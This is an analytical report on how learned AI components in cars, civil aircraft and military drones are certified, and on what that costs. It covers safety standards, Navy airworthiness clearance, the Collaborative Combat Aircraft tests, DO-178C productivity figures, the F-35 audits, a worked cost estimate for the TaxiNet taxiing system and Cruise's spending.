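A 2022 EU regulation allows driverless cars to be approved in limited numbers. UN negotiators have drafted a worldwide regulation on automated driving and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. Their approach combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety argument, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from cars in service. A manufacturer preparing an application now should check which text applies.

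Two voluntary documents help manufacturers organise the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two main road standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to components that use AI, including their data and training. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on reasoning and evidence. It lists topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it calls for an independent assessor, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance.

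A safety case for TaxiNet could start with the claim that the aircraft leaves the runway at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Two claims would support it, one about how rarely the network triggers the backup and one about how reliably the monitor and brakes respond, each with its own test record. The assessor would then question the unstated assumption that the monitor still works in the conditions that make the network fail.

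A structured safety case helps an outside reviewer see where to challenge the argument. But the people who write it also want it to succeed, and a tidy structure can hide thin evidence. American manufacturers can also keep their safety cases private. Under European type approval, an official sees the argument before sale, but may have little experience judging training data.

### When the service approves its own aircraft

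A military aircraft does not need a civil certificate. In the US Navy, the head of the Naval Air Systems Command has final responsibility for the airworthiness of every Navy and Marine Corps aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (Lyon, 2022) explains how a new system gets that officer's approval. Lyon was a Navy commander, and in this study at the Naval Postgraduate School he examined how the process would apply to a neural network that refuels a drone in flight.

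The Navy clears a system in stages, with separate interim clearances for bench, laboratory, ground and then flight tests. At each stage, engineers fix the configuration, choose the standards and test points, gather data, and pass the results to specialists. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the next stage. Only the last stage leads to permanent clearance for fleet use.

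The permanent clearance usually allows less than the flight-test clearance. During a test, engineers watch the aircraft's readings from a control room and the airframe carries extra instruments, so the aircraft can safely fly closer to its limits. This is a problem for a network, because the people most able to notice odd behaviour leave just as the aircraft begins to meet conditions that the tests did not include.

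In the Navy's system, TaxiNet could start testing immediately, because a bench clearance needs little evidence. A naval authority can also accept a known shortfall if it judges the risk worth taking, which DO-178C does not allow a civil applicant to do. This flexibility suits weapons, because delaying them can also lead to deaths. However, the authority that accepts the risk is part of the organisation that wants the aircraft.

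### The naval refuelling study

Lyon chose refuelling because long-range drones will need it. The US Air Force usually refuels through a rigid boom, which an operator in the tanker steers into the receiving aircraft. The Navy's tankers trail a hose about 50 feet long that ends in a basket called a drogue. Nobody in the tanker can complete the contact, so the drone has to fly its own probe into the drogue.

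The drogue is 27 inches across, so its rim is about 0.34 m from its centre. TaxiNet's controller can tolerate an error of half a metre on a runway, but a drone with that error would miss the drogue. The drogue also moves in the tanker's wake, and a drone that follows it too aggressively can hit the hose or the tanker.

In 2022 Lyon found no military airworthiness policy on how testers should produce evidence about a neural network. A 313-page Pentagon guide to testing used the word "unmanned" only once and did not use "autonomous" at all. He judged that traditional methods would take too long, cost too much and still give an incomplete picture of what a network could do. He proposed using formal methods, simulation, laboratory tests and flights on a substitute aircraft, in that order, before testing the drone itself. For the learning process, he adopted EASA's W-shaped model.

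He also compared the network with a student pilot. A student learning to refuel must complete six contacts by day and six by night, while an instructor scores the deviations and adds a personal judgement. The comparison gives testers a familiar standard, but twelve contacts are weaker evidence for a network. By the failure-free formula, twelve successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 22% of attempts. An instructor can pass a student on so little evidence because people who can refuel in calm air usually cope with slightly different light or a drogue of another colour, but testers can't assume the same of a network.

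Lyon's study was a plan whose flight tests had not yet been done, so it is evidence about the gap in policy in 2022 but does not show whether the method works.

### Why civil methods fit combat only in part

A network that steers a military transport along a taxiway does the same job as a civil one, so its developers could reuse most of a civil certification file. Combat functions, however, fall outside the civil documents. ED-324 goes no higher than level C, while an error in close formation or weapon release can be catastrophic. Its first edition also excludes reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train air-combat controllers, and the committee does not expect its analysis of that gap before mid-2027. Civil methods assume that an applicant can list the operating conditions, but an enemy will try to create conditions that are not on the list.

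Capdevila Llompart assessed the civil framework against a military refuelling system and proposed a NATO standardisation agreement to fill the gaps. Such an agreement would help allies accept each other's aircraft, but evidence about how neural networks behave against an opponent would still be missing.

Even fewer rules cover robotic ground vehicles. The US military airworthiness documents that Lyon lists do not apply to them, and Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms. The developers of the Army's robotic truck would analyse its hazards under MIL-STD-882E, and officials would accept the remaining risks, with the Army's acquisition executive accepting the most serious. The Army also requires a safety release, a document that lists hazards and precautions, before soldiers take part in tests. None of these rules specifies how to show that a network can recognise a soldier lying in long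 grass.

On the civil side, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. A new EU machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning. The regulation exempts machinery built for military use.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in late 2026

The most advanced American test of military approval is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing jet drones to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics makes one design, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the other, the YFQ-44A. The drones use separate software for flying and for the mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. The mission software takes basic directions from a pilot in another aircraft and works out the details,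 such as a route around a no-fly zone.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off and was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics blamed the crash on an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, an error that conventional software can make as easily as a learned component. Defense One (2026) quotes the company's statement that "technical authorities endorsed the software changes" before flights resumed about six weeks after the crash.

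Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response vindicated a decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. His argument is reasonable, because losing a drone over a desert costs money but kills no one, and this loss exposed an error that might otherwise have appeared in service. But it holds only if testing finds the errors before squadrons depend on the aircraft.

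The Air Force chose both designs for production on 16 June, before several basic demonstrations had taken place (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). In October, an F-22 pilot controlled one of the Anduril drones from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The first formation flight under Shield AI's mission software followed in November, and the software also carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

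On 1 December, Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported the first missile shot from a CCA's internal weapons bay. The target was digital, as it had been when a YFQ-44A fired earlier in the year. Such a shot tests whether the missile leaves the aircraft safely and whether the data links work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the system can tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one. Even as a test of firing, one success shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%.

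For now, a person decides whether to fire. The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons". In the same release, General Dale White says they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot. The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves each shot and the software performs the steps. An assessor would still want to know how long the approval lasts, and whether the pilot can withdraw it if the radio link fails or the target turns out to be an airliner.

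Two drones of each type left Nevada for Florida in early December to join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026) point out in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the flight of roughly 1,785 miles would have required special clearances, because the FAA restricts where even military drones may fly. The Air Force can declare its own aircraft airworthy, but it cannot by itself admit them to airspace that airliners use. The Air Force aims to have the first drones ready for operations towards the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032.

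### Too slow, and too fast

Developers complain that the standards cannot keep up. The joint committee will have spent more than seven years on a first edition that excludes reinforcement learning and everything above level C. Lyon warned that if the armed forces kept their old test methods, the country would fall behind its rivals. The committee replies that it limited the first edition deliberately, to confine a new technology to functions where a mistake is unlikely to kill many people. Delaying TaxiNet does little harm, but delaying a system that could prevent crashes, such as one that warns of an occupied runway, could lead to deaths.

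The opposite complaint is that authorities are approving systems before there is enough evidence. The CCA programme chose its production designs before the drones had flown in formation under their mission software. California's freeway ban on Waymo and Senator Gallego's warning about the rushed weapons directive reflect the same concern.

Defence departments have long bought systems before testing ends, so learned components are not the only reason for such haste. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing the T-7, a piloted training jet, although most of its developmental testing will not finish until April 2028.

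The habit is riskier for a network because late corrections are harder to confine. If Emerald Flag exposes a fault in a network's weights, the developers may have to repeat tests the network had already passed, while the factory continues to build aircraft. So far, the Air Force has mostly announced milestones reached for the first time. A production contract could limit the risk by making each batch depend on published results, such as unintended actions per flight hour.

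## Setting the baseline: what conventional safety-critical software costs

Fixing errors late in development is expensive in any kind of software, and developers were paying heavily for approval long before neural networks. Working out how much a learned component adds to the cost requires knowing what the conventional alternative costs.

A common measure is the number of finished lines of code per person per day, counting time spent on requirements, design, reviews, tests and records as well as coding. A 2009 study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated the cost of certifying a new aircraft communications system. It gave a range for each assurance level, based on industry experience under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C.

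| Assurance level | Lines per person per day | Person-days for 10,000 lines | Cost at $1,200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | 833 to 3,333 | $1.0 million to $4.0 million |
| B | 8 to 20 | 500 to 1,250 | $0.6 million to $1.5 million |
| C | 15 to 40 | 250 to 667 | $0.3 million to $0.8 million |
| D | 25 to 64 | 156 to 400 | $0.2 million to $0.5 million |

The daily rate is an assumption. Ten thousand lines of code is a plausible size for a conventional version of the taxiing aircraft's steering function, once it includes sensor checks, operating modes and fault handling. That program would take one to three person-years at level C and about four to fifteen at level A.

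The ranges overlap, so the level alone doesn't predict cost well. A fast team at level A writes 12 lines a day, compared with 8 for a slow team at level B. Other cost models in the Eurocontrol study gave less pessimistic estimates than these figures.

One project fits the range for level A. Between 2013 and 2017, a Brazilian company and an American supplier developed the software for a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The project took 270,560 hours and produced about 170,000 lines of code, or roughly five lines per eight-hour day. The published figures do not separate the supplier's share, so the rate is approximate.

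### Where the effort goes

Level A has nine more objectives than level C (71 compared with 62), but each line of code takes at least three times as much work. Most of the extra work is verification, which is the subject of 43 of the 71 objectives. The standard also requires an independent checker for 30 of the 71, compared with 5 at level C.

The rule for stopping the taxiing aircraft, for example, needs at least four tests at level A. At level C, one test that triggers a stop is enough to run the stop command, though checking the requirements may take more. Engineers have to write, review, run and record every extra test, and repeat much of that work if the rule changes.

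Staffing on the Brazilian project followed the same pattern, rising from 7 people during planning to 12 for requirements, 40 for design, 45 for coding, 50 for integration and a peak of 55 for verification. On the NH90 military helicopter, too, the legally required approval process accounts for most of the effort and cost of developing avionics software.

Certification explains only part of the slowness. Experienced teams writing important embedded software whose failure cannot kill anyone may manage up to about 16 lines a day, which is within the range for level B. Software that has to respond on time, on a small processor attached to real machinery, must be written carefully whether or not an authority will inspect it.

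### Why prices per line mislead

Vendors of development services or testing tools sometimes quote a price per line of code. The table implies $100 to $400 at level A and $30 to $80 at level C. Buyers should be wary of comparing such figures between suppliers.

Suppose a program costs $2 million and has 10,000 lines of working code, or $200 a line. If the supplier also counts 10,000 lines of comments and blank space, the cost per line falls to $100, although the program and its total cost are the same. Counting reused or tool-generated code also lowers the cost per line. A programmer who does the same job in 8,000 lines can raise the cost per line even if the total cost goes down.

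Quotes also differ in what they include. One supplier may price only the tests, while another also includes requirements, tool qualification and meetings with the authority. Companies selling testing tools have a reason to make the work look expensive without them, while bidders for a contract want it to look cheap. Total hours for a defined set of evidence are a better basis for comparison, but they still leave out the cost of errors that reach passengers, which ran to billions of dollars for the 737 MAX.

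### Why cost grows faster than size

The Brazilian company planned its project with COCOMO II, a widely used cost model. In its basic form, effort in person-months depends on size as follows:

*effort* = 2.94 × *size*^*E* × *M*

Size is in thousands of lines, and *M* combines adjustments for factors such as required reliability and team skill. The exponent *E* depends on the project, and the company's engineers arrived at 1.11. With that value, doubling a program's size multiplies the effort by 2.16, and a program ten times as large takes about 13 times the effort.

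The company expected the project to take 140,000 lines of code, 1,257 person-months and just under 31 months, but it took 170,000 lines, 1,780 person-months and 54 months. Putting the true size into the formula gives about 1,560 person-months, so underestimating the size accounts for more than half of the extra effort. The rest may reflect the checking that level A requires, which the general-purpose model does not treat separately.

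In a larger example, SAVI, an aerospace industry programme that aims to find design errors earlier, puts the F-35 fighter's code at about 175 times the F-16's and the development effort at an estimated 300 times. These figures imply that effort grows as code size to the power of 1.10, almost the same exponent as in the Brazilian project. The 300 may therefore come from a cost model of this kind and not from records of hours worked. Growth at this rate is much slower than exponential, although SAVI calls it exponential.

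One reason for the growth is that parts of a program affect one another. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and twenty parts in 190. Feiler (2018), in *Architecture-Centric Virtual Integration Practice with AADL*, describes what can happen when engineers strengthen a system's encryption from 128 to 256 bits. The processor has more work, so messages arrive later, which can disrupt the timing of other functions and create a new hazard. Even a short delay can matter, as it did when the taxiing aircraft braked for the baggage cart.

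Such problems can arise even when every part passes its own tests. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009), a study for the SAVI programme, describes flight controls that become less stable although every task meets its deadline, because the moment when the software reads its sensors varies slightly from cycle to cycle. It also describes programs that slow down because another part of the computer is using the same memory.

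### The price of finding errors late

Engineers usually discover these interactions when they assemble the system. According to earlier studies cited by Feiler and colleagues, developers introduce 70% of faults early in a project but find 80% of all faults only during integration testing or later. By then a repair costs at least 16 times as much as it would have earlier.

Suppose correcting a project's 100 faults immediately would cost $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. If 80 of them remain until integration and then cost 16 times as much to correct, the total rises to $1.3 million. Part of the increase comes from repeated work, since changing one requirement can mean new code, tests, reviews and records.

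The multiplier is very uncertain. In a 2018 episode of SEI Podcasts, Feiler said that fixing a problem at system integration costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it early, which would raise the cost in the example to at least $24 million. The faults that survive longest may also be the hardest, and would have been expensive to fix at any stage. If so, comparing early and late repairs exaggerates the savings from early detection.

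Rework is still a large part of the total cost by any of these estimates. Feiler's 2018 slides put software rework after unit testing at about half the cost of developing a whole system. They put software's share of that cost at 45% in 1997 and 66% in 2010, and projected 88% for 2024. If both estimates are right, this rework accounts for more than half of all spending on software.

### The 2009 forecast for airliners

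SAVI's members include Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin and the FAA. They wanted suppliers to connect computer models of their parts before building anything, which they call virtual integration. For the 2009 study, a team in the United States, France and Britain spent two months building and analysing a model of an aircraft. They calculated its weight, electrical power, computer load and end-to-end delays. The method could detect when suppliers used different units or formats for the same data, errors that normally appear only when the real parts are connected.

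In the same study, Feiler and colleagues wrote that the amount of code on an aircraft had doubled every four years since the mid-1990s. Their much-repeated forecast was that it would reach 27 million lines in the 2010s and cost more than $10 billion to develop. That is about $370 a line, near the top of the range for level A in the table.

According to slides from AVSI (2012), the consortium that runs SAVI, the analysts stopped the trend line at 27 million because they considered anything larger unaffordable, and they labelled that size an assumed limit. It was therefore not really a prediction of how much code an aircraft would have. The $10 billion was estimated with COCOMO II rather than taken from the accounts of a real aircraft. Both figures reflect what the industry feared in 2009 and shouldn't be used as the price of an airliner's software today.

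The trend is hard to check against later aircraft because there are few new data points. Neither Airbus nor Boeing has introduced a wholly new airliner of its own design since the Airbus A350 entered service in 2015. AVSI's chart gives 4 million lines for the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, and doubling every four years would have taken that to about 128 million by 2015. SAVI's *Exponential Growth of System Complexity* still describes the doubling as current and says it has lasted at least five decades. That claim needs newer evidence, since the industry was already calling the trend unaffordable in 2009.

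Virtual integration has had some success since the forecast. In a US Army trial on the CH-47 Chinook helicopter, engineers spent six weeks on a model and found 20 major integration problems. Feiler says this avoided a 12-month delay in a 24-month programme. Finding these problems is good evidence that the method works, but the 12-month figure is an estimate, because nobody ran the programme without the model.

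Feiler also cites a projected saving of $2 billion on a $10 billion aircraft if developers detect 33% of errors earlier. This 20% saving is roughly consistent with his other figures, since rework is half the cost and removing a third of it would save about 17%. The *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative*, the programme's own study, attributes the savings to avoided rework. Contractors have still been slow to adopt the method, partly because they doubt that the savings justify the cost of building the models.

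### The F-35

The F-35 shows the effects of complex software, new electronics and aircraft production all running late together. It is a useful case for combat aircraft but a poor measure of what DO-178C costs, because the armed services approve the aircraft under their own rules. The problems below also do not come from machine learning.

Block 4 is a programme of new weapons, radar improvements and other upgrades for the F-35. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (September 2025), an audit for Congress, reports that the programme's estimated cost rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion. The higher figure dates from 2021, and the Pentagon had not updated it. The programme has also reduced what it plans to deliver. Officials expected to finish this smaller version in 2031 at the earliest, five years after the original date for all 66 capabilities.

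Many of these capabilities depend on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion hardware and software package that is about three years late. Software caused part of the delay. Tests revealed unstable radar and cockpit displays, and pilots found that the system did not start reliably, because of both software and hardware flaws. But the main processor's design was also immature, and a set of missile-warning sensors was still in testing.

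Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft while it worked on these problems. In July 2024 the programme began accepting jets that could not fight, to keep them from piling up at the factory, and by May 2025 it had accepted 174. The programme withheld about $5 million per jet, which would total about $870 million if it did so for all 174. In 2024 the company delivered 110 aircraft, all late, by an average of 238 days.

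The programme also discovered problems late. Its most realistic simulator was about a year behind the aircraft in service, so engineers could not use it to try out new capabilities during development. Officials acknowledged that they needed to update it faster.

Keeping the F-35 flying will cost far more than Block 4. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026) puts the cost for the US fleet at $1.6 trillion until 2088, or around $650 million for each of the roughly 2,500 planned aircraft. That sum covers pilots, mechanics, repairs, parts and modifications. Between the 2021 and 2025 financial years, the share of time an aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time it could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%.

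Air Force officials blamed the latest drop in readiness on scarce parts, corrosion and new jets that could not fight because their software was late. The programme's recovery plan calls for $13.7 billion in extra funding, more than half of it for spare parts and repair materials, which suggests that software is not the main obstacle to readiness.

The table separates the software from the totals as far as GAO's figures allow.

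| F-35 figure | What it covers | Part that GAO attributes to software |
|---|---|---|
| Block 4, $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion | New weapons, sensors, electronics and software | No separate amount |
| TR-3, $1.9 billion and three years late | Processor, memory, sensors and software | One of several causes of delay; no separate amount |
| 174 jets accepted without combat capability | Aircraft waiting for TR-3 to mature | Late software, along with hardware |
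| Over $100 million in redirected fees | Money that Lockheed Martin could no longer earn by delivering on time | All of it, for more software laboratory capacity |
| $1.6 trillion for sustainment | People, parts, repairs and modifications | No separate amount |
| Mission-capable rate, 67% to 44% | The whole US fleet | One of three causes of the 2025 drop |

The laboratory figure is the only cost in the table that GAO ties to software alone. The $16.5 billion and $1.6 trillion figures also include a great deal of hardware, so neither is the price of the F-35's software. There is stronger evidence that software delays the rest of a program. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, warns that a weapon with a few million lines of code may need a decade for the software alone.

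### What the Pentagon spends on software already in service

Engineers sustain software by writing, testing and installing new code, not by replacing worn parts as mechanics do with hardware. The Pentagon's definition of software sustainment includes corrections, security changes and upgrades that add new functions, so some sustainment spending goes to development.

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2019) gives a Pentagon estimate of at least $15 billion for weapon software over fiscal years 2019 to 2023, or about $3 billion a year. Software work on a single aircraft type can cost much less. The Air Force's software group at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia supported $8.4 million a year of work on the C-5, a large transport aircraft.

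GAO also tracked a narrower category, the software work that the services must be able to do in their own facilities in case of war.

| Service | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $33 million | $75 million | $75 million | $232 million |
| Navy | $3 million | $7 million | $77 million | $0 |
| Air Force | $393 million | $451 million | $605 million | $596 million |
| Total | $429 million | $533 million | $757 million | $828 million |

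The Navy reported none of its software maintenance in 2018, contrary to Pentagon policy, because it regarded the work as engineering rather than depot maintenance. The software maintenance reported by the Army and Air Force together rose 94% in six years, from $426 million to $828 million. Part of that increase may reflect better reporting, since the Army's figure tripled in the last two years.

Nobody knew the full cost because the accounting systems had large gaps. The Pentagon's main database of contractors' costs received no data from the government's own software centres. The Army's system for operating costs could record software sustainment costs but did not, and the Navy's left out some systems on ships. The $15 billion figure, now seven years old, is therefore a minimum.

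More recent totals cover all of sustainment. GAO puts operation and support at about 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost. The 2026 defence authorisation act ended the Pentagon's duty to report growth in those costs in its yearly reviews to Congress, so outsiders may find them harder to track.

These gaps can distort comparisons with learned components. A developer may record every hour spent retraining a network but have no equivalent record for the conventional program it replaced. The network would then look more expensive partly because its costs were recorded more completely.

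### Whether AI coding tools lower the baseline

The lines-per-day figures predate the current generation of AI coding tools, so the baseline may have moved. Tools that only speed up coding would have a limited effect, though. Suppose a level A team finishes five lines per person per day and spends a fifth of its time writing code. A 10,000-line program would take 2,000 person-days. If a tool wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 1,600 person-days, because the requirements, reviews and tests would remain.

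Experience with older code generators supports this caution. These tools turn a detailed design into code by fixed rules, so they can faithfully reproduce a mistake in the design. The Brazilian team used qualified generators, but its project still averaged only about five lines a day. Feiler also notes that generated software on the F-35 had integration problems.

Unlike the older generators, AI tools can also draft requirements, tests and links between documents. Claude Code helped the developers of the verifier Vibecheck work quickly, but they did not have to produce a certification file. Developers of airborne software would have to either check everything the tool produces or qualify the tool, as with automatic labelling. Qualifying a general-purpose AI tool would be hard, because it may give different answers to the same request and its supplier may update it often.

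The largest saving may come from using AI to find mistakes in requirements and designs. If rework takes half of the 2,000 days, a tool that removed a third of it would cut the total to about 1,670 days, nearly as large a saving as eliminating coding. A tool that produced code faster than people could review it might increase the total, since each extra line needs its own evidence.

To find out whether the tools make conventional software cheaper, a company would have to compare the total hours spent on similar programs at the same assurance level, with and without the tools, and count the errors found after integration. Measuring only how quickly programmers produce code would miss most of the cost. If the tools do make conventional software much cheaper, a learned component will look more expensive by comparison, unless they also reduce the work of collecting, labelling and checking its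 data.

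## Estimating what a learned component costs to develop

Most of the money spent developing a learned component goes into data and tests. The component needs much less code than the conventional program it replaces, so an estimate based only on code would be too low. The table compares the costs up to first approval of TaxiNet and the conventional steering function, a program of about 10,000 lines that gets the aircraft's position from a satellite receiver.

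| Cost head | Conventional function | Learned component | Change | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Detailed enough to write code from | A few targets, plus a list of operating conditions | Detail shrinks; list of conditions grows | Included in lines per day |
| Code or data | 10,000 lines | A few hundred lines and many thousands of images | Code shrinks; data is new | Code: 15 to 40 lines a day at level C. Data: up to 60% of project time |
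| Labelling | None | A correct distance and heading for every image | New | $0.02 to $15 per item |
| Training | None | Computing time and repeated trials | New | Only for much larger models |
| Simulation | Tests the steering rule | Also has to produce realistic pictures | Grows | No separate figure |
| Physical tests | Confirm a design that engineers can inspect | Supply evidence that inspection cannot | Grows | Hourly rates for military aircraft |
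| Monitor and backup | Sometimes needed | Nearly always needed | Usually new | Same lines-per-day figures as other code |
| Approval work | Follows an established standard | Starts with agreeing what evidence counts | Grows | No separate figure |

The figures for data and labelling come from *Cost Estimation Guidance for AI Software Development Projects* (Minkiewicz, 2025), a paper for professional cost estimators. The labelling range is a rough guide at best, because it covers everything from social media posts to medical scans and comes from a company that sells labelling.

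Training accounts for little of the cost here, although it gets the most attention in public discussion of AI costs. Minkiewicz cites an estimate of $600,000 for training the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which took about 150,000 hours of processor time. The small taxiing network has about 750 weights, and an ordinary computer can train it. Paying people to decide what to train it on costs far more than the training itself.

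### Why counting lines of code fails

COCOMO II, the model that the Brazilian fly-by-wire team used, starts from the size of the program. If the small taxiing network runs on 200 lines of code, the formula gives about half a person-month, using the team's exponent and no other adjustments. Counting each weight as a line raises this to two person-months. For the industrial version, with two million parameters, the same method gives more than 1,100 person-years, although nobody writes those parameters by hand.

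Size also doesn't reflect which images the developers chose. Fremont and colleagues greatly improved TaxiNet by retraining it on better-chosen images, without using more of them. A cost model based on the number of lines of code, weights or even images would give the same estimate for both versions.

Minkiewicz goes through the four usual ways of estimating software costs and finds problems with each:

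- Experts can judge a project from experience, but few have experience of AI projects.
- Estimators can start from a similar finished project, but there is rarely one similar enough, and tools change so quickly that old records soon lose their value.
- Formulas such as COCOMO II reflect the past projects that their designers fitted them to, which were mostly conventional.
- Adding up the cost of each task works only if the tasks are known in advance, and nobody knows how many rounds of data collection and training a network will need.

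The last problem is especially awkward for safety-critical work. A developer can pay for another round of training, get a worse network and have to pay again, as Fremont and colleagues found with their extra images of the runway crossing.

Minkiewicz would keep size and complexity in the formulas and add the dataset's size, quality and uniqueness, and information about training. The paper recommends combining several methods, giving a range instead of a single number, and revising it as the project goes on. It warns that poor data can raise a project's cost by 50% to 100%, although that figure also comes from a company that sells AI development.

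This advice is sensible, but it isn't yet a cost model. Minkiewicz gives no formula and says the next step is to collect figures from real projects. The paper's six phases run from planning to maintenance and don't include a separate phase for approval by an authority. Someone estimating the cost of an aircraft project would have to add that phase without any past projects to base it on.

### A worked estimate for TaxiNet

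The estimate below is illustrative. It uses the earlier figure of 100 images for each of 7,776 combinations of conditions and the conventional estimate's rate of $1,200 per person-day. The cost of the aircraft and its crew, $2,000 an hour, is an assumption, and the numbers of person-days are guesses.

| Cost head | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 250 person-days | $0.30 million |
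| Collecting images | 777,600 images, one every 5 seconds, or 1,080 hours of taxiing | $2.16 million |
| Labelling | $1 per image | $0.78 million |
| Training and model checks | 500 person-days | $0.60 million |
| Simulation | 500 person-days | $0.60 million |
| Physical tests | 530 hours of taxiing | $1.06 million |
| Monitor and backup | 5,000 lines at $200 each | $1.00 million |
| Approval work | 500 person-days | $0.60 million |
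| **Total** | | **$7.1 million** |

At this daily rate, a dollar buys 24 seconds of a person's time. That is enough to check a label from a satellite receiver, but probably not to measure the aircraft's position by hand. The physical tests consist of 30 hours of normal taxiing, to see how often the network triggers the monitor, and 500 hours in which testers trigger the monitor and brakes once a minute, for a total of 30,000 times.

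The monitor needs only level C at taxiing speed. The estimate assumes level A, with a productivity of six lines of code per person per day, to test whether a monitor developed to even the most rigorous level would account for most of the total. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | New total |
|---|---|
| 58,848 images, as in the research dataset for the small network | $4.4 million |
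| Monitor at level C, at the cheapest rate ($30 a line) | $6.2 million |
| Labels at $0.02 each | $6.3 million |
| Monitor at level A, at the dearest rate ($400 a line) | $8.1 million |
| Labels at $15 each | $18 million |
| Three rare events added to the conditions | $28 million |
| No credit for the monitor, so 30,000 hours of failure-free taxiing | $66 million |
| Ten rare events added to the conditions | $3 billion |

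The number of conditions affects the total most, because each rare event added, such as a dirty lens, doubles the number of images. Photographing every combination would cost $3 billion, which no developer would pay, so developers would argue that most combinations don't matter. The cost of the project would then depend on how much of that argument the authority accepted.

Simulated images can lower the cost because the simulator supplies the correct labels. If nine tenths of the images came from a simulator at negligible cost, the total would fall to about $4.5 million. The developers would need to show that the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough, which could reduce the saving.

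The monitor's price matters much less than whether the authority gives credit for it. Even at the highest rate, the monitor costs $2 million and replaces about $59 million of taxiing. If the authority rejected the argument, the developers would have paid for the monitor and would still need the 30,000 hours of taxiing.

A conventional steering function at level C would cost $0.3 million to $0.8 million, though that figure may leave out simulation and physical tests. The learned version still costs nearly $5 million without those tests and with the monitor also at level C, about six times the top of the conventional range. The two functions do not do quite the same job, because the conventional one needs a good satellite signal and the network needs only a camera.

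### When nobody knows what evidence is enough

The estimate assumes that the authority approves the network after the developers have done the listed work. In a NASA presentation to the FAA, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) argues that the inability to establish appropriate assurance "drives cost of development uneconomically high", delays adoption and leaves the risks unknown.

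The presentation contains no cost figures, but the effect can be calculated. If a $7.1 million application has a 50% chance of approval, developers spend an average of $14.2 million per approved function. If an accepted standard raised the chance to 90%, the average would fall to $7.9 million, even with testing costs unchanged. Waiting for a standard also costs money. Keeping twenty people on the project for the six months that ED-324 has been delayed would cost about $2.6 million.

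Neogi explains why a few good tests are not enough for a neural network. Physical behaviour usually changes smoothly, so a metal beam that holds at two loads will normally hold at those in between, whereas a network that reads two similar pictures correctly may still misread a third. A careful development process probably produces better networks, but Neogi does not consider that correlation sufficient evidence on its own.

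To keep assurance affordable, Neogi recommends using machine learning only where it is necessary, keeping critical functions simple, and designing the system so that independent parts keep it safe when the learned part fails. TaxiNet's monitor follows the last recommendation, but it is harder to show that machine learning is necessary on a runway where satellite navigation already works well.

The argument applies less directly to American cars, which need no federal approval before sale. Companies put robotaxis on the road even though there was no accepted standard. They still had to spend heavily to find out whether the cars were safe, and they could lose permission to operate afterwards.

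### What robotaxi companies have spent

Cruise has the most detailed public accounts because its parent company, General Motors, had to report them. The figures below come from General Motors' annual filing for 2024.

| Cruise, in billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | 3.05 | 3.28 | 3.07 | 9.39 |
| Special charges included in expenses | 1.06 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 2.64 |
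| Revenue | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Cash used in operations | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

Cruise spent $5.9 billion, $6.7 billion (without the special charges) or $9.4 billion in three years, depending on the row. The special charges include those for changing employees' stock awards in 2022 and for restructuring in the next two years. Most of the expenses were for people, but the filing does not show how many of them worked on writing software, labelling images, running taxis or preparing evidence for regulators.

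Michigan Public (2024) reported more than $10 billion in operating losses since GM bought control of Cruise in 2016, against less than $500 million in revenue. GM had planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025.

Cruise used more cash in 2024, the first full year after California suspended its permits, than in either of the two previous years. When General Motors ended its funding that December, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, not the cost of approval. Fortune (2024) reported that GM expected to save $1 billion a year while moving some of the work into its own technical teams.

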